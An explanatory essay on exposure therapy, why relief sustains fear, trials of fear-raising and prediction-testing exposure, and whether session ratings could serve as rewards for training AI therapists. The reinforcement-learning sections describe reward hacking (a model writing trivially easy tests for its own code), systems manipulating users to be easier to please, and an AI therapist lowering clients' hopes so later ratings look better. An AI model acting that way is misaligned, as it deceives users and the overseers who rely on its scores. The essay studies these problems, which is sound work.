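# Productive discomfort in psychotherapy and the limits of session-level client ratings

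## Therapy sessions, the ways they are rated, and what an AI could be trained on

Psychotherapy treats mental distress through conversation and guided practice, and some widely used treatments are unpleasant while they last. People with phobias approach what they fear, people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) revisit a traumatic memory, and people with obsessive doubts learn to go without reassurance that would calm them only briefly. Therapists have reasons to expect this kind of discomfort to help. Other discomfort comes from bad therapy, such as a careless remark, a pace the client cannot bear, or a therapist who has misread the problem. Many clinics ask clients to rate each session, but it is far from clear that these ratings can distinguish useful discomfort from harmful discomfort. This problem now also matters to developers who train AI systems to do therapeutic work, because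 they need a score to train them on.

Panic disorder is a condition of sudden attacks of intense fear and a lasting dread of the next one. Suppose a client with the disorder had an attack on a bus six years ago and has not boarded one since. In her fifth session, she and her therapist ride a bus across town for forty minutes. Her heart pounds, and for part of the way she is sure she will faint, but she stays on. She goes home shaken. This is exposure therapy, in which a person repeatedly and deliberately faces what they fear without escaping or neutralizing it, so the treatment depends on her staying on the bus.

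On the evening after a bus ride with her therapist, a client might rate the session low because she had a horrible afternoon, or very high because she is proud of herself and grateful that the therapist sat next to her throughout. Neither rating would show whether the ride will help or harm her in the long run. Three months later, she could be taking the bus to work, or she could have quit treatment because the ride frightened her.

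### Rating a session and measuring symptoms

The shortest of the common forms is the Session Rating Scale (SRS), by the psychologists Scott Miller, Barry Duncan and Lynn Johnson. At the end of the session, the client marks four 10 cm lines to show how far she felt respected and understood, whether the goals and topics were relevant to her, how well she and the therapist fit together, and how the session was overall. The therapist measures each mark to the nearest centimeter and adds up the scores, for a maximum of 40. According to CORC, a British organization that publishes guidance on outcome measures for young people, the developers advise therapists to ask about any total below 36 and any single line below 9. If the client on the bus marks 10, 9, 7 and 9, her total is 35 and the therapist should ask about the 7. The cut-offs are this high because clients tend to give high scores on all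 such forms, so scores bunch at the top of the scale (a ceiling effect). None of the four lines measures fear, so she could be terrified for forty minutes and still mark 40 without contradicting herself.

The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) covers the relationship at more length. Following the psychologist Edward Bordin, it divides the therapeutic alliance into three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and the bond between client and therapist. According to the rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, the full form has 36 statements, twelve for each part, and the client rates each from 1 (never) to 7 (always), for a total between 36 and 252. Clinics more often want something quicker. On its *Working Alliance Inventory* page, CCMH, a network of American college counseling centers, offers members the short revised form as a regular check on the relationship. That form's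 twelve statements include that the therapist likes the client and that the two of them work together on setting goals. Blueprint, which sells software to therapists, scores each part of the short form from 4 to 20, which means it uses a five-point scale instead of a seven-point one, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the version. In the bus example, the statements about tasks matter most, because a client can hate the ride and still agree that she ought to be riding buses.

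Symptom questionnaires cover the client's life outside the session. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of suicide. For each one, such as "Little interest or pleasure in doing things", the client reports how often it has bothered her over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Totals run from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, the protocol of a Swedish trial, suggests treating a change of 5 points as clinically relevant. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way, with seven items on anxiety, such as feeling nervous or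 on edge and being unable to stop worrying, and totals from 0 to 21. Health services set recovery thresholds on both scales.

The bus ride would hardly affect a GAD-7 that the client filled in the same evening, because the questionnaire covers the past two weeks and one bad afternoon barely changes an answer. None of its seven items is about avoidance, either. Someone who avoids buses altogether may be fairly calm on most days and score low, and her score could well rise for some weeks once she starts riding them.

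### Rewards for a reply, a session and a later result

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For chatbots, this usually starts with people comparing two replies and picking the better one. Asking a person about every reply would cost too much, so developers train a second model to predict these choices, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. This reward model then scores the replies.

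An AI therapist could be trained on a turn-level reward for each reply, a session-level reward for each conversation (such as an SRS total), or a delayed reward for the client's state weeks or months later (such as the fall in their GAD-7 score). Developers of other dialogue systems already combine the first two. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes AI sales agents that receive turn-level scores from fixed rules about repetition, length and tone, and a much less frequent session-level reward.

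The later a reward comes, the harder it is to tell which reply earned it. If an AI gives 40 replies in each of 12 sessions, the change in the client's GAD-7 score is one number for 480 replies, and a new job or medicine can also affect it. The problem arises even within one conversation. In work on emotional-support dialogue, *MICA* (2026) criticizes methods that reduce a whole exchange to a single reward, because they give little guidance about any particular turn. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on how many turns ahead to simulate when valuing a reply. Two turns worked best. A shorter view may miss delayed effects on the user, and a longer one adds noise from intervening events. But two turns last only a few minutes, while a bus ride that makes a client anxious takes weeks to help, if it helps at all.

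There is still a good argument for delaying the rating, because training a chatbot on users' immediate satisfaction with its advice rewards it for making them expect good results, whether or not those results follow. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting the rating only after users have seen how their decision turned out, and simulates the outcome to avoid the wait. Simulating whether a purchase suited the buyer seems much easier than simulating what three months of therapy will do for a particular client.

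### Myopic training

How often an AI is scored is separate from how much its training counts future rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to maximize its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later, with later ones usually counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the present step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so only r₀ counts and the AI gains nothing from the later effects of its reply.

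Suppose the client asks whether she really has to ride again tomorrow. A comforting reply that lets her off scores 8, and the next two replies score 5 each. An encouraging reply scores 4, and the next two score 8 and 9. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the comforting course totals 8 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 16.55 and the encouraging one 4 + 7.2 + 7.29 = 18.49, so the AI learns to encourage. With γ at zero, only the first score counts, so it learns to comfort.

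People still propose myopic training, mainly because they worry about manipulation. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a content recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Training on human feedback creates the same problem, because a system can get better ratings by changing what people want until they are easier to please. An AI therapist trained to maximize ratings over many sessions might spend the early ones lowering a client's hopes so that later sessions compare well. Myopic training does not reward this, because lowered hopes can raise only the ratings of later sessions.

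Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. Their paper, *MONA*, addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behavior its designers would not want. In one task, a model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, and its final reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivially easy. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but stopped the reward for the code from affecting how the model learned to write tests. The measured reward fell, but the code did better on held-back, high-quality tests.

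*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows the drawback of myopia, or optimizing only for immediate reward. An AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, for a reward of −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100, so the total reward is positive over three or more steps. Exposure therapy follows the same pattern of an early loss and later gains. The paper notes that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers describe a different situation, and it names therapy chatbots as a product whose main value may lie in influencing people for the better. A rule about how far ahead the AI optimizes therefore cannot remove the incentive to convert Bob while keeping the incentive to get a client in exposure therapy onto the bus.

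Short horizons also encourage some kinds of bad influence. Clickbait, another of their examples, gets attention at once but loses trust later, so a system will choose it if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further. A reply that soothes the client tonight but leaves her more afraid of buses next month would follow the same pattern.

Farquhar and colleagues try to restore the lost foresight by having an overseer judge each step when it happens, estimate how useful it will be later, and add that approval to the immediate reward. If a psychologist adds 5 points to the encouraging reply in the example above, its total is 9 and the other reply's is 8, and the AI still gains nothing from later scores. But the overseer has to predict the consequences without checking them. When the researchers let approval in a loan-application task depend on the result that a frozen model reached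 from each step, reward hacking returned. A GAD-7 score from three months later therefore could not serve as the reward in this scheme. The AI would learn to use exposure only as well as its overseers could predict the benefit, for example from trials with earlier clients.

The method does not prevent flattery within a single reply, and its inventors did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks. In a blog post on the same work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend this trade-off, arguing that one-step tricks are easier to judge than long plans and usually less dangerous. Their argument seems weaker for therapy than for computer code, because a hundred replies that are each pleasing on their own could keep a client avoiding buses for years, even without a plan.

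Setting γ to zero also does not guarantee myopia. Krueger and colleagues built a small game in which an agent that optimizes only for the present round should defect against its future self, but some learning methods with γ at zero learned to cooperate. Adding an outer procedure that periodically copied the best-performing learners could also restore the long-term incentive. A company that trained every reply myopically, but kept whichever version of its AI therapist retained the most clients after a month, would be running a similar outer procedure.

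### Three questions and the statistics for them

The bus ride raises three easily confused questions: whether discomfort causes benefit, whether ratings fall when sessions are hard, and whether ratings predict later benefit. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. Session ratings would steer an AI away from a useful bus ride only if the ride lowers the client's score. If she gives it 38 out of 40, the ratings do no harm in that case, although they may still fail to distinguish that ride from one that didn't help her.

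Researchers test causation with randomized trials, in which they assign people by chance to, for example, exposure or a gentler treatment. They often report the result as a standardized difference, d, which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within the groups. If the exposure group ends with an average PHQ-9 score of 9, the other group with 12, and the standard deviation is 6, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the exposure group would be better off than the average person in the other group. The statistic g is d corrected for small samples. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48.

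Unpleasant treatments are particularly hard to evaluate because the people who suffer most may leave. Intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they stayed. Suppose 100 people start exposure and 70 finish. If 49 of the finishers and 6 of the 30 who left recover, the recovery rate is 70 percent among finishers but 55 percent among everyone who started. Suppose another 100 people start a gentler treatment and 90 finish. If 54 of the finishers and 1 of the 10 who left recover, the rates are 60 and 55 percent. Exposure leads by ten points among finishers, but the two treatments tie among everyone who started. The calculation depends on knowing, or estimating, what happened to those who left.

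To find out whether ratings fall after hard sessions, researchers need records of many sessions from the same clients, because people use rating scales differently. A generous client may rate her worst session higher than another client rates his best.

The usual statistic for prediction is the correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relation. Suppose session ratings correlate at 0.3 with later improvement on the PHQ-9, and the standard deviation of improvement is 6 points. Clients whose ratings are one standard deviation above average would then improve, on average, by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points more than clients with average ratings. The same correlation could arise because clients who were already getting better felt warmer toward their therapists. Researchers therefore also look for within-person effects, in this case whether a client does better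 than usual after a session she rated higher than she usually does.

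## Theory: why relief can keep fear going

The client who had a panic attack on a bus is still afraid of buses six years later, even though she has not had another attack on one. She has hardly ridden a bus in that time, so she has had little chance to learn what happens when she does. She has, however, learned repeatedly that she feels better when she avoids them.

### How escape strengthens itself

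Suppose she tried once on her own, in the second year. The doors closed, her heart sped up, she thought she was about to faint, and she got off at the next stop. Within minutes the fear faded. Because relief came straight after she got off, she feels a stronger pull to do so the next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more likely because it removed something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment.) With repetition she leaves sooner, at the first flutter in her chest, until eventually she doesn't board at all and the relief comes from deciding to walk.

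That last step puzzled early learning theorists. A rat that hears a warning tone and runs to another compartment in time receives no shock, but rats receive no shock most of the time anyway. *Safety out of control* explains that it was hard to see how the absence of a shock could reward anything. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer answered with two-factor theory, which *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* traces to the middle of the twentieth century. In his account, the animal first learns that the tone signals a shock and comes to fear the tone. Running then removes the fear, and the drop in fear is the reward.

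On this view, avoidance can easily outlast the danger. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received shocks they could not escape about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same moment. The animals still fled, faster and faster over the next 20 trials, and kept fleeing for many more. They did not stay past the time when the shock used to come until after 270 trials.

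Reassurance can work in the same way, except that another person supplies the relief. *Maximizing exposure therapy* (Craske, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) describes Roberto, a father with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition involving intrusive thoughts and rituals that temporarily quiet them. Images of suffocating his newborn son horrified him. He often asked his wife to tell him what a good father he was, and he had stopped tucking his children in at night. If her answer calms him, the relief rewards him for asking, though only studies of real families can show how often this happens.

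### The prediction that never gets a test

Escape also keeps the belief behind the fear from being tested. The woman who got off the bus didn't faint, but she can attribute that to getting off. *Emotional Processing of Fear* (Foa and Kozak, 1986) describes two beliefs that persist this way. Many patients think that anxiety, once it starts, will last until they escape. Others think that the anxiety itself will cause a heart attack or drive them insane, a belief that is especially common in agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to leave. Someone who always leaves early cannot find out that either belief is wrong.

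Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, gave the best-known rule for learning of this kind:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is how strongly the person expects harm, and λ is what actually happens, with 0 meaning no harm. The difference between them is the surprise. The learning rate is α, which reflects how noticeable the cue is, multiplied by β, which depends on the outcome. ΔV is the change in expectation after one trial.

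Say the client expects to faint on a bus with a probability of 0.8 and has a learning rate of 0.3. She rides and doesn't faint, so her expectation changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.24, to 0.56. A second ride brings it to 0.39 and a third to 0.27. The steps shrink because each ride surprises her less. If she instead gets off each time before the moment she expected to faint, she never tests her expectation, and it stays at 0.8.

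The rule can also represent partial protection. In its full form, V is the sum of the values of all the cues present, and a cue that signals safety has a negative value. Suppose the therapist in the next seat has a value of −0.5. The client now expects only 0.3, so a safe ride lowers the value of the bus by 0.09, to 0.71 rather than the 0.56 it would reach without the therapist. If she learns about both cues at the same rate, the therapist's value also falls, to −0.59, and the therapist seems more protective than before. The therapist's presence, which she was most grateful for that afternoon and might reward with a high rating, could have made the ride less useful.

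Craske and colleagues use the same reasoning against what they call safety signals, such as a companion, a phone or a packet of pills. These relieve distress while they are present, but the fear can return without them. Roberto therefore did his exercises without his wife. The evidence is mixed. In one study they cite, people with contamination fears who used hygienic wipes after exposure had no greater return of fear than people who went without. Craske and colleagues still advise phasing such aids out, and they accept a gradual pace only because some clients would otherwise quit.

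The rule also suggests that one difference between useful and harmful discomfort is whether the feared event happens. If the client does faint, λ is 1 and her expectation rises from 0.8 to 0.86. Similarly, Foa and Kozak would expect a person's fear of dogs to grow if a dog badly mauled them during a session. A therapist who sneers at a client who dreads ridicule also confirms the client's fear. All of these clients go home upset, but so does the client who stayed on the bus without fainting, so distress that evening doesn't show whether the discomfort was useful or harmful.

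### Does fear have to fall during the session?

Foa and Kozak explain exposure with emotional processing theory, which describes a fear as a structure in memory that links a situation, the person's reactions to it, and what both mean. A runner chased by a rival with a baton and a runner chased by an attacker with a club may move in much the same way, but only the second is fleeing a threat. To change a fear, exposure has to activate this structure and then supply information that conflicts with it. The decline of the fear itself, which Foa and Kozak call habituation, is part of that information. If the client's heart slows while the bus is still moving, she learns that anxiety can end without escape. Foa and Kozak treat three things as signs of progress: fear at the start of a session, a fall during it, and a lower starting level at the next one.

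Fear can take a long time to fall. In the reviewed studies of real-life exposure, heart rates began to drop after about 20 minutes in people with specific phobias, but people with agoraphobia showed little reduction in the first hour. On this theory, a forty-minute bus ride may be too short. Too much fear could also be a problem, because very high arousal may stop a person from taking in the new information, although findings available in 1986 were mixed. A good session would therefore produce clear fear, but not so much that it blocks learning, and would last until the fear subsides.

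A quick fall in anxiety does not always mean that treatment is working, as one of their cases shows. A man who felt contaminated by urine had some put on his arm in each exposure session. His anxiety shot up, fell sharply within three to five minutes, and was just as high the next day. He had been imagining the spots frozen, so that they could not spread, and then ignoring them. Once the therapists found a way around this, his anxiety fell gradually, as it did in most patients. Before then, he could have rated himself very calm at the end of a session while making no progress.

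Inhibitory learning theory starts from the fact that fears come back. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), Bouton reviews experiments on extinction, the fading of a learned response when a signal repeatedly comes without the event it used to predict. In one, animals learned to fear a signal in eight trials that paired it with a shock, then received 84 trials without the shock in a different setting. Their fear was gone after about 20 trials without the shock, but it returned when they met the signal in the original setting. Fear can also return with the passage of time, or after a shock that comes without the signal. Bouton concludes that extinction leaves the old memory in place and adds a new one. The signal becomes ambiguous, and the context determines which memory comes to mind, just as it determines what "Fire!" means in a movie theater or a shooting gallery.

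This is a serious objection to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Bouton names among the theories that wrongly imply unlearning. The rule keeps only the current expectation of 0.27, not the earlier 0.8, so it cannot explain why the client might panic again when she rides alone a year later. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, discuss a model that keeps the idea of surprise but lets a person store separate values for situations that seem to have different causes. The client might keep 0.8 for buses in general and learn something close to 0 for buses with her therapist. Her fear would then drop quickly but could easily return. Slowly revising the old value would take more rides, but the improvement would last longer. If they are right, the client who feels better soonest is not necessarily the least likely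 to relapse, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing in the clinic.

Michelle Craske and her co-workers turned the animal findings into advice for therapists, an approach later called inhibitory retrieval theory. An exposure exercise should make the gap between the expected harm and the actual outcome as wide as possible, and it should end when the prediction has had a fair test, whether or not the fear has fallen. *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy* (Craske, Kircanski and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who expects to faint five or more miles from home. Driving six miles should teach her more than driving two, however frightened she is. Roberto said he was 80 percent certain that he would try to suffocate his son if he rested his hand on the sleeping boy's neck for ten minutes. Shorter times did not raise his expectation, so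 he and his therapist settled on ten. Afterwards they discussed what he had feared, what had happened and what had surprised him.

The same therapists no longer talk clients out of their predictions before an exercise, because a client who expects less harm has less to be surprised by. The Rescorla–Wagner rule alone gives this practice little support. If a talk lowers the client's expectation of harm from 0.8 to 0.4, one safe ride then lowers it to 0.28, compared with 0.56 without the talk. Skipping the talk makes sense if its effect wears off, or if the therapist's words, like the therapist's presence in the next seat, are a protection the client will later have to do without.

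On Craske's account, a session needs no particular amount of fear. The client has to expect harm, pay attention, and stay long enough to see that it doesn't come. Her fear may stay high until the end without making the session less useful, and some of the recommended methods, such as doing exercises in random order, tend to keep it high. The aim is for her to tolerate fear, not to feel as much of it as possible. Therapists may occasionally arrange a bad outcome, such as a real rejection for someone with social anxiety, so that a single later rejection doesn't bring back all of the fear. The distinction between a harmful session and a useful one is therefore less clear than the mauling example suggests.

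Under Foa and Kozak's 1986 theory, it would be a warning sign if the client stepped off the bus still shaking. For Craske, the session could still have been excellent if the client had been sure she would faint by the third stop and did not. Foa and her colleagues have since moved closer to Craske's view. According to *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes*, their revised theory includes competing memories and takes account of evidence that a fall in fear within a session does not reliably predict who will recover. However, Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann write in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for Craske's account "remains elusive".

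### Comfort now or exposure now

Under either theory, exposure can make a person feel worse before she feels better. An invented example shows how much the length of the scoring period could then matter. Suppose comfort, meaning reassurance and permission to avoid buses, makes the client's week 1 point better for 12 weeks and has no effect after that. Suppose exposure makes her week 2 points worse for four weeks, has no effect for the next four, and then makes every week 3 points better.

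| Weeks counted | Comfort, total | Exposure, total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −8 |
| 8 | 8 | −8 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 15 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 | 28 |

The running total for exposure overtakes the total for comfort only in week 15, so adding up the scores over any shorter period favors comfort. But her weekly score is higher with exposure from week 9, when it is 3 points compared with 1 for comfort, so a measure of her present state can favor exposure six weeks before a running total does.

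Learning theory gives a reason to expect fear to decline over repeated exposures, but it does not supply any of these numbers. It cannot show that real patients spend a month worse off, or that comfort stops helping after 12 weeks. It also does not show that clients rate sessions by how they felt rather than by what they think they achieved. Bouton's experiments are a reason to doubt that the 3 points would continue without interruption.

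Discounting later weeks heavily can make exposure score lower than comfort, even if exposure's weekly gain of 3 points never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, comfort totals 7.2 points and exposure 6.0. With a factor of 0.95, comfort totals 9.2 and exposure 32.4.

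## Exposure trials: does more fear bring more benefit?

In Foa and Kozak's theory, clear fear at the start of a session is a good sign, and therapists are often advised to maximize it. Researchers can test that advice by giving every patient exposure and varying how frightening it is, when it stops, or what the patient pays attention to.

### Exposure for panic, OCD and PTSD

In *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment*, Richter, Hamm and colleagues (2026) treated panic disorder with agoraphobia in twelve sessions of about 100 minutes over nine weeks. Patients first learned how such fears arise and persist. Sessions four to six were interoceptive exposure, in which patients deliberately brought on bodily sensations that frightened them, such as dizziness or a pounding heart. In sessions seven and eleven they rode a bus, and in sessions eight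 to ten they faced the three situations that troubled them most. They gave up their safety behaviors, stayed until their fear had dropped to 2 or less on a ten-point scale, and then repeated the exercise.

In exposure and response prevention, people with OCD face whatever triggers the obsession and then hold back from the ritual. Someone who keeps checking the front door might go to bed without returning to the lock. *Extinction and beyond* describes a harder case, a patient who fears that blasphemous thoughts lead to Hell. The patient repeats blasphemous statements, imagines damnation and does not pray for forgiveness. No exercise can test a prediction about the afterlife, yet the clinicians have often treated similar patients successfully. They suggest that the reason may be habituation, in which a response fades simply because the trigger is repeated. Such cases are hard to explain if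 exposure works only by disproving predictions.

The best-studied exposure therapy for PTSD is prolonged exposure (PE). It is trauma-focused, meaning it works directly on the memory or meaning of the trauma. Patients approach safe places and people they have been avoiding, and they revisit the memory itself (imaginal exposure). The course in *PTSD treatment impacts on pain* (2026) has 13 sessions of 90 minutes.

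Exposure treatments do far better than no treatment. In *Primum Non Nocere (First Do No Harm)*, Jayawickreme, Cahill and colleagues (2014) pooled data from four randomized trials on 361 women who had PTSD after an assault and who completed the trials. Of those who received prolonged exposure (PE) or another treatment that included exposure, 91.6 percent improved by more than the measurement error, compared with 36.4 percent of those on a waiting list. Stricter standards give lower figures. In a 2024 review by Kristen Benito and colleagues, cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations*, just under half of patients had a clinically significant fall in anxiety after cognitive behavioral therapy with exposure. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, and evoking more fear during exposure is one possible way to achieve it.

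### Raising fear on purpose

Richter's team randomly assigned 124 patients to the panic treatment described above or to a version with extra fear. In the raised-fear group, patients hyperventilated or did another interoceptive exercise while on the bus or in the crowd, or they described the catastrophe they expected. Whenever their fear fell by two points, they repeated the exercise or the description, until two further attempts failed to raise it.

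This made the exercises slightly more frightening. In the individually chosen situations, fear during the first ten minutes averaged 4.2 out of 10 in the raised-fear group and 2.7 in the ordinary group. On the bus rides, fear barely differed between the groups, perhaps because some patients had never been afraid of buses.

Both groups improved a great deal, but by the end of treatment the raised-fear group had improved less on two of the four primary outcomes. Clinicians' ratings of overall severity, on a seven-point scale, fell by 1.2 points with raised fear and by 1.9 without it (d = 0.46). Scores on a questionnaire about panic and agoraphobia fell by 10.7 points with raised fear and by 15.1 without it (d = 0.36). The groups did not differ significantly on general anxiety or avoidance. Four months later the raised-fear group had largely caught up, and the groups did not differ significantly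 on any of the four outcomes.

Richter and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so the temporary disadvantage they found is less convincing than their failure to find any advantage. They also did not record how often patients used the extra exercises. The gap in fear was only about 1.5 points, in the lower half of the scale, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when patients are terrified. It also cannot show that fear is unnecessary, because every exposure involved some fear.

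The result is also a problem for Craske's group, which recommends deepened extinction, in which the patient gets used to at least one of two feared things on its own and then faces both together. Patients who had practiced dizziness in the clinic and then made themselves dizzy on a bus were doing roughly that, but they did not improve more than the other group. One possible reason is that the extra exercises raised fear without raising the patients' expectations of disaster, which were about the same in both groups.

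One older trial supports the opposite view. Craske and co-workers reported in 1997 that patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia did better when their exposure was combined with interoceptive exercises than when it was combined with breathing retraining. But breathing retraining taught the comparison group a way to calm themselves, which could have worked as a safety signal. Exposure alone might also have done better than exposure with breathing retraining. In the newer trial, both groups had three sessions of interoceptive practice, and the trial tested only whether more of it at the most frightening moments would add any benefit.

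### Waiting for fear to fall, or testing a prediction

Even if extra fear doesn't help, the choice of when to end an exercise may matter. Michael Treanor, Michelle Craske and colleagues (2025) compared two rules for ending an exercise in 89 adults with social anxiety disorder or panic disorder, who had nine weekly sessions. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In the fear-reduction group, patients repeated an exercise until their fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, then did exactly the same exercise at home. In the prediction group, patients named a feared outcome that could be observed, such as fainting or hearing an openly rejecting remark, and rated how likely it was. They then did an exercise to test the prediction, discussed what they had learned and rated the likelihood again.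 For homework, they varied the setting.

According to Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*, the fear-reduction and prediction groups did equally well on the primary outcomes, interviewers' ratings of distress and self-reported symptoms at follow-up. The fear-reduction group, whose patients waited for their fear to fall, averaged 28 minutes of exposure per session, compared with 11 in the prediction group. Over eight exposure sessions, that comes to about 226 and 88 minutes, a difference of more than two hours. The longer exposure was not necessarily more distressing, since a short test of a patient's worst prediction may be more frightening than a long, milder exercise.

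Right after treatment, 43 percent of the prediction group had reached a clinically significant improvement in self-reported anxiety, compared with 13 percent of the fear-reduction group. This large gap comes from the secondary analyses, and there was no similar gap in the primary outcomes at follow-up. Craske, who developed the prediction approach, also supervised the therapists in both groups, so a replication by a team with no stake in the result would be useful. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two styles in 1,328 patients with OCD and found no significant difference in how many responded.

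Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, made the comparison with traumatic memories. They gave 60 patients a single 90-minute session. Half retold the event repeatedly for an hour. The other half first named something they feared would happen during the retelling, such as suffocating or losing control, and made it specific enough to test. If a patient felt safer with the therapist in the room, the therapist left. The feared outcome did not occur in 81 of 88 exercises.

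A week later the patients listened to a recorded account of their own trauma while the researchers measured heart rate, sweating and distress. The two groups reacted similarly. On a PTSD questionnaire that runs from 0 to 80, scores had fallen from 55.5 to 48.2 in the prediction group and from 54.9 to 49.3 in the other group. Worry about what a reminder might do to them fell more in the prediction group, but that group had started out more worried, so it had more room to improve. With 60 people the trial could reliably detect only large differences, and one session may be too short a test.

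A week after the session, patients rated how burdensome it had been on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 84 with prediction testing and 78 without. They also rated how they looked back on the session, from negative (0) to positive (100), and those averages were 69 and 66. At least on average, then, patients can find a session very hard and still think fairly well of it. However, a session rating collected as they left might have been different.

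*Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy or behavioral experiments?* (2025) reports a clearer result from a trial of 249 adults, mostly young, who were anxious about public speaking. Each had one intensive session. One group tested their predictions by speaking and reviewed the result afterwards. Another challenged their predictions in discussion before speaking. The third spoke without discussing what they expected. Both groups that discussed their expectations ended up less anxious than the group that did not. Testing predictions by speaking did slightly better than challenging them beforehand, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it took less time.

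These results give only modest support to Craske's advice not to talk clients out of their predictions before an exercise. Talking first left less room for surprise, but the exercise still worked nearly as well. Changing the expectation at some point seems to be what matters.

### Surprise is not the same as learning

The largest set of exposure records supports a similar view. Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023), in *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, analyzed 8,484 exercises, with treatment results for 605 patients. Before each exercise, such as taking a crowded bus on a hot day without a phone, patients wrote down the outcome they feared and rated its probability from 0 to 100. Afterwards, they rated the extent to which it had happened and how likely it would be next time.

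These ratings can be used to separate how much an outcome surprised a client from how much the client's expectation then changed. Suppose two clients each rate the chance of fainting at 80, and neither faints. Both had a surprise of 80 points, but one now puts the chance at 70 and the other at 20. Pittig's team described this difference with the learning rate from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, here called α. It is 10/80, or 0.125, for the first client and 60/80, or 0.75, for the second. The average across patients was 0.65, with a quarter of them below 0.5 and another quarter above 0.83.

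The learning rate predicted improvement most strongly (β = 0.36, where β works much like a correlation after allowing for other factors), followed by the change in expectation (β = 0.24). The average size of the surprise did not predict improvement (β = 0.05). A model with the number of diagnoses, medication and similar factors explained 7 percent of the variation in improvement, and adding the learning rate raised this to 18 percent. Patients who expected more harm before their exercises improved less on average.

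This does not refute the idea that surprise drives learning. Pittig and colleagues point out that the theory is about differences between exercises for the same person, who should learn more from the ones that surprise them more. Patients differ from each other in other ways, and one who is certain of a heart attack may be more severely ill than one who thinks it is as likely as not. Patients who were already recovering may also have found it easier to revise their expectations, and nobody measured symptoms often enough to see whether recovery or the change in expectations came first.

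Still, the finding is a reason not to judge an exercise by how dramatic it was. A client can be very surprised by what happens and still explain it away as luck or the result of having the therapist there. Clients who generally feel bad may be more likely to do this. In the prediction group of the Treanor trial, Rosenberg and colleagues found that patients who had felt more fear, sadness and other negative emotions over the past month than other patients lowered their strongest expectations less.

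In these records, patients expected more harm before exercises with a therapist than before exercises alone, and the exercises with a therapist produced larger changes. The therapist's presence therefore looks less harmful than the Rescorla–Wagner example of the therapist on the bus might suggest. Therapists may have chosen harder tasks, and patients may have explained away less of what happened when they could talk it over with someone.

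A fall in fear during sessions may still matter, at least for PTSD. *Choosing the right track* (Hoeboer, 2022) lists eleven earlier studies of whether a fall in distress during PE sessions goes with recovery, and only two found that it did. Almost all of them compared patients with one another, whereas Hoeboer's team followed 86 patients from session to session. When a patient's distress fell more during a session, that patient's symptoms tended to improve afterwards, but an improvement in symptoms did not predict a later fall in distress. This order of events fits Foa and Kozak's original idea better than most later evidence does, though the study was not an experiment.

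All the patients in these studies faced what they feared, so comparing one style of exposure with another cannot show how much facing the fear itself contributes. The evidence that it matters comes mainly from the comparison with untreated people, which tests the whole treatment, including the explanation and the therapist's attention. As for maximizing distress, Richter's team tested more fear and Treanor's tested longer exposure, and neither found a benefit.

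### When symptoms get worse for a while

For PTSD, estimates of how many patients get worse during treatment run from none to two thirds.

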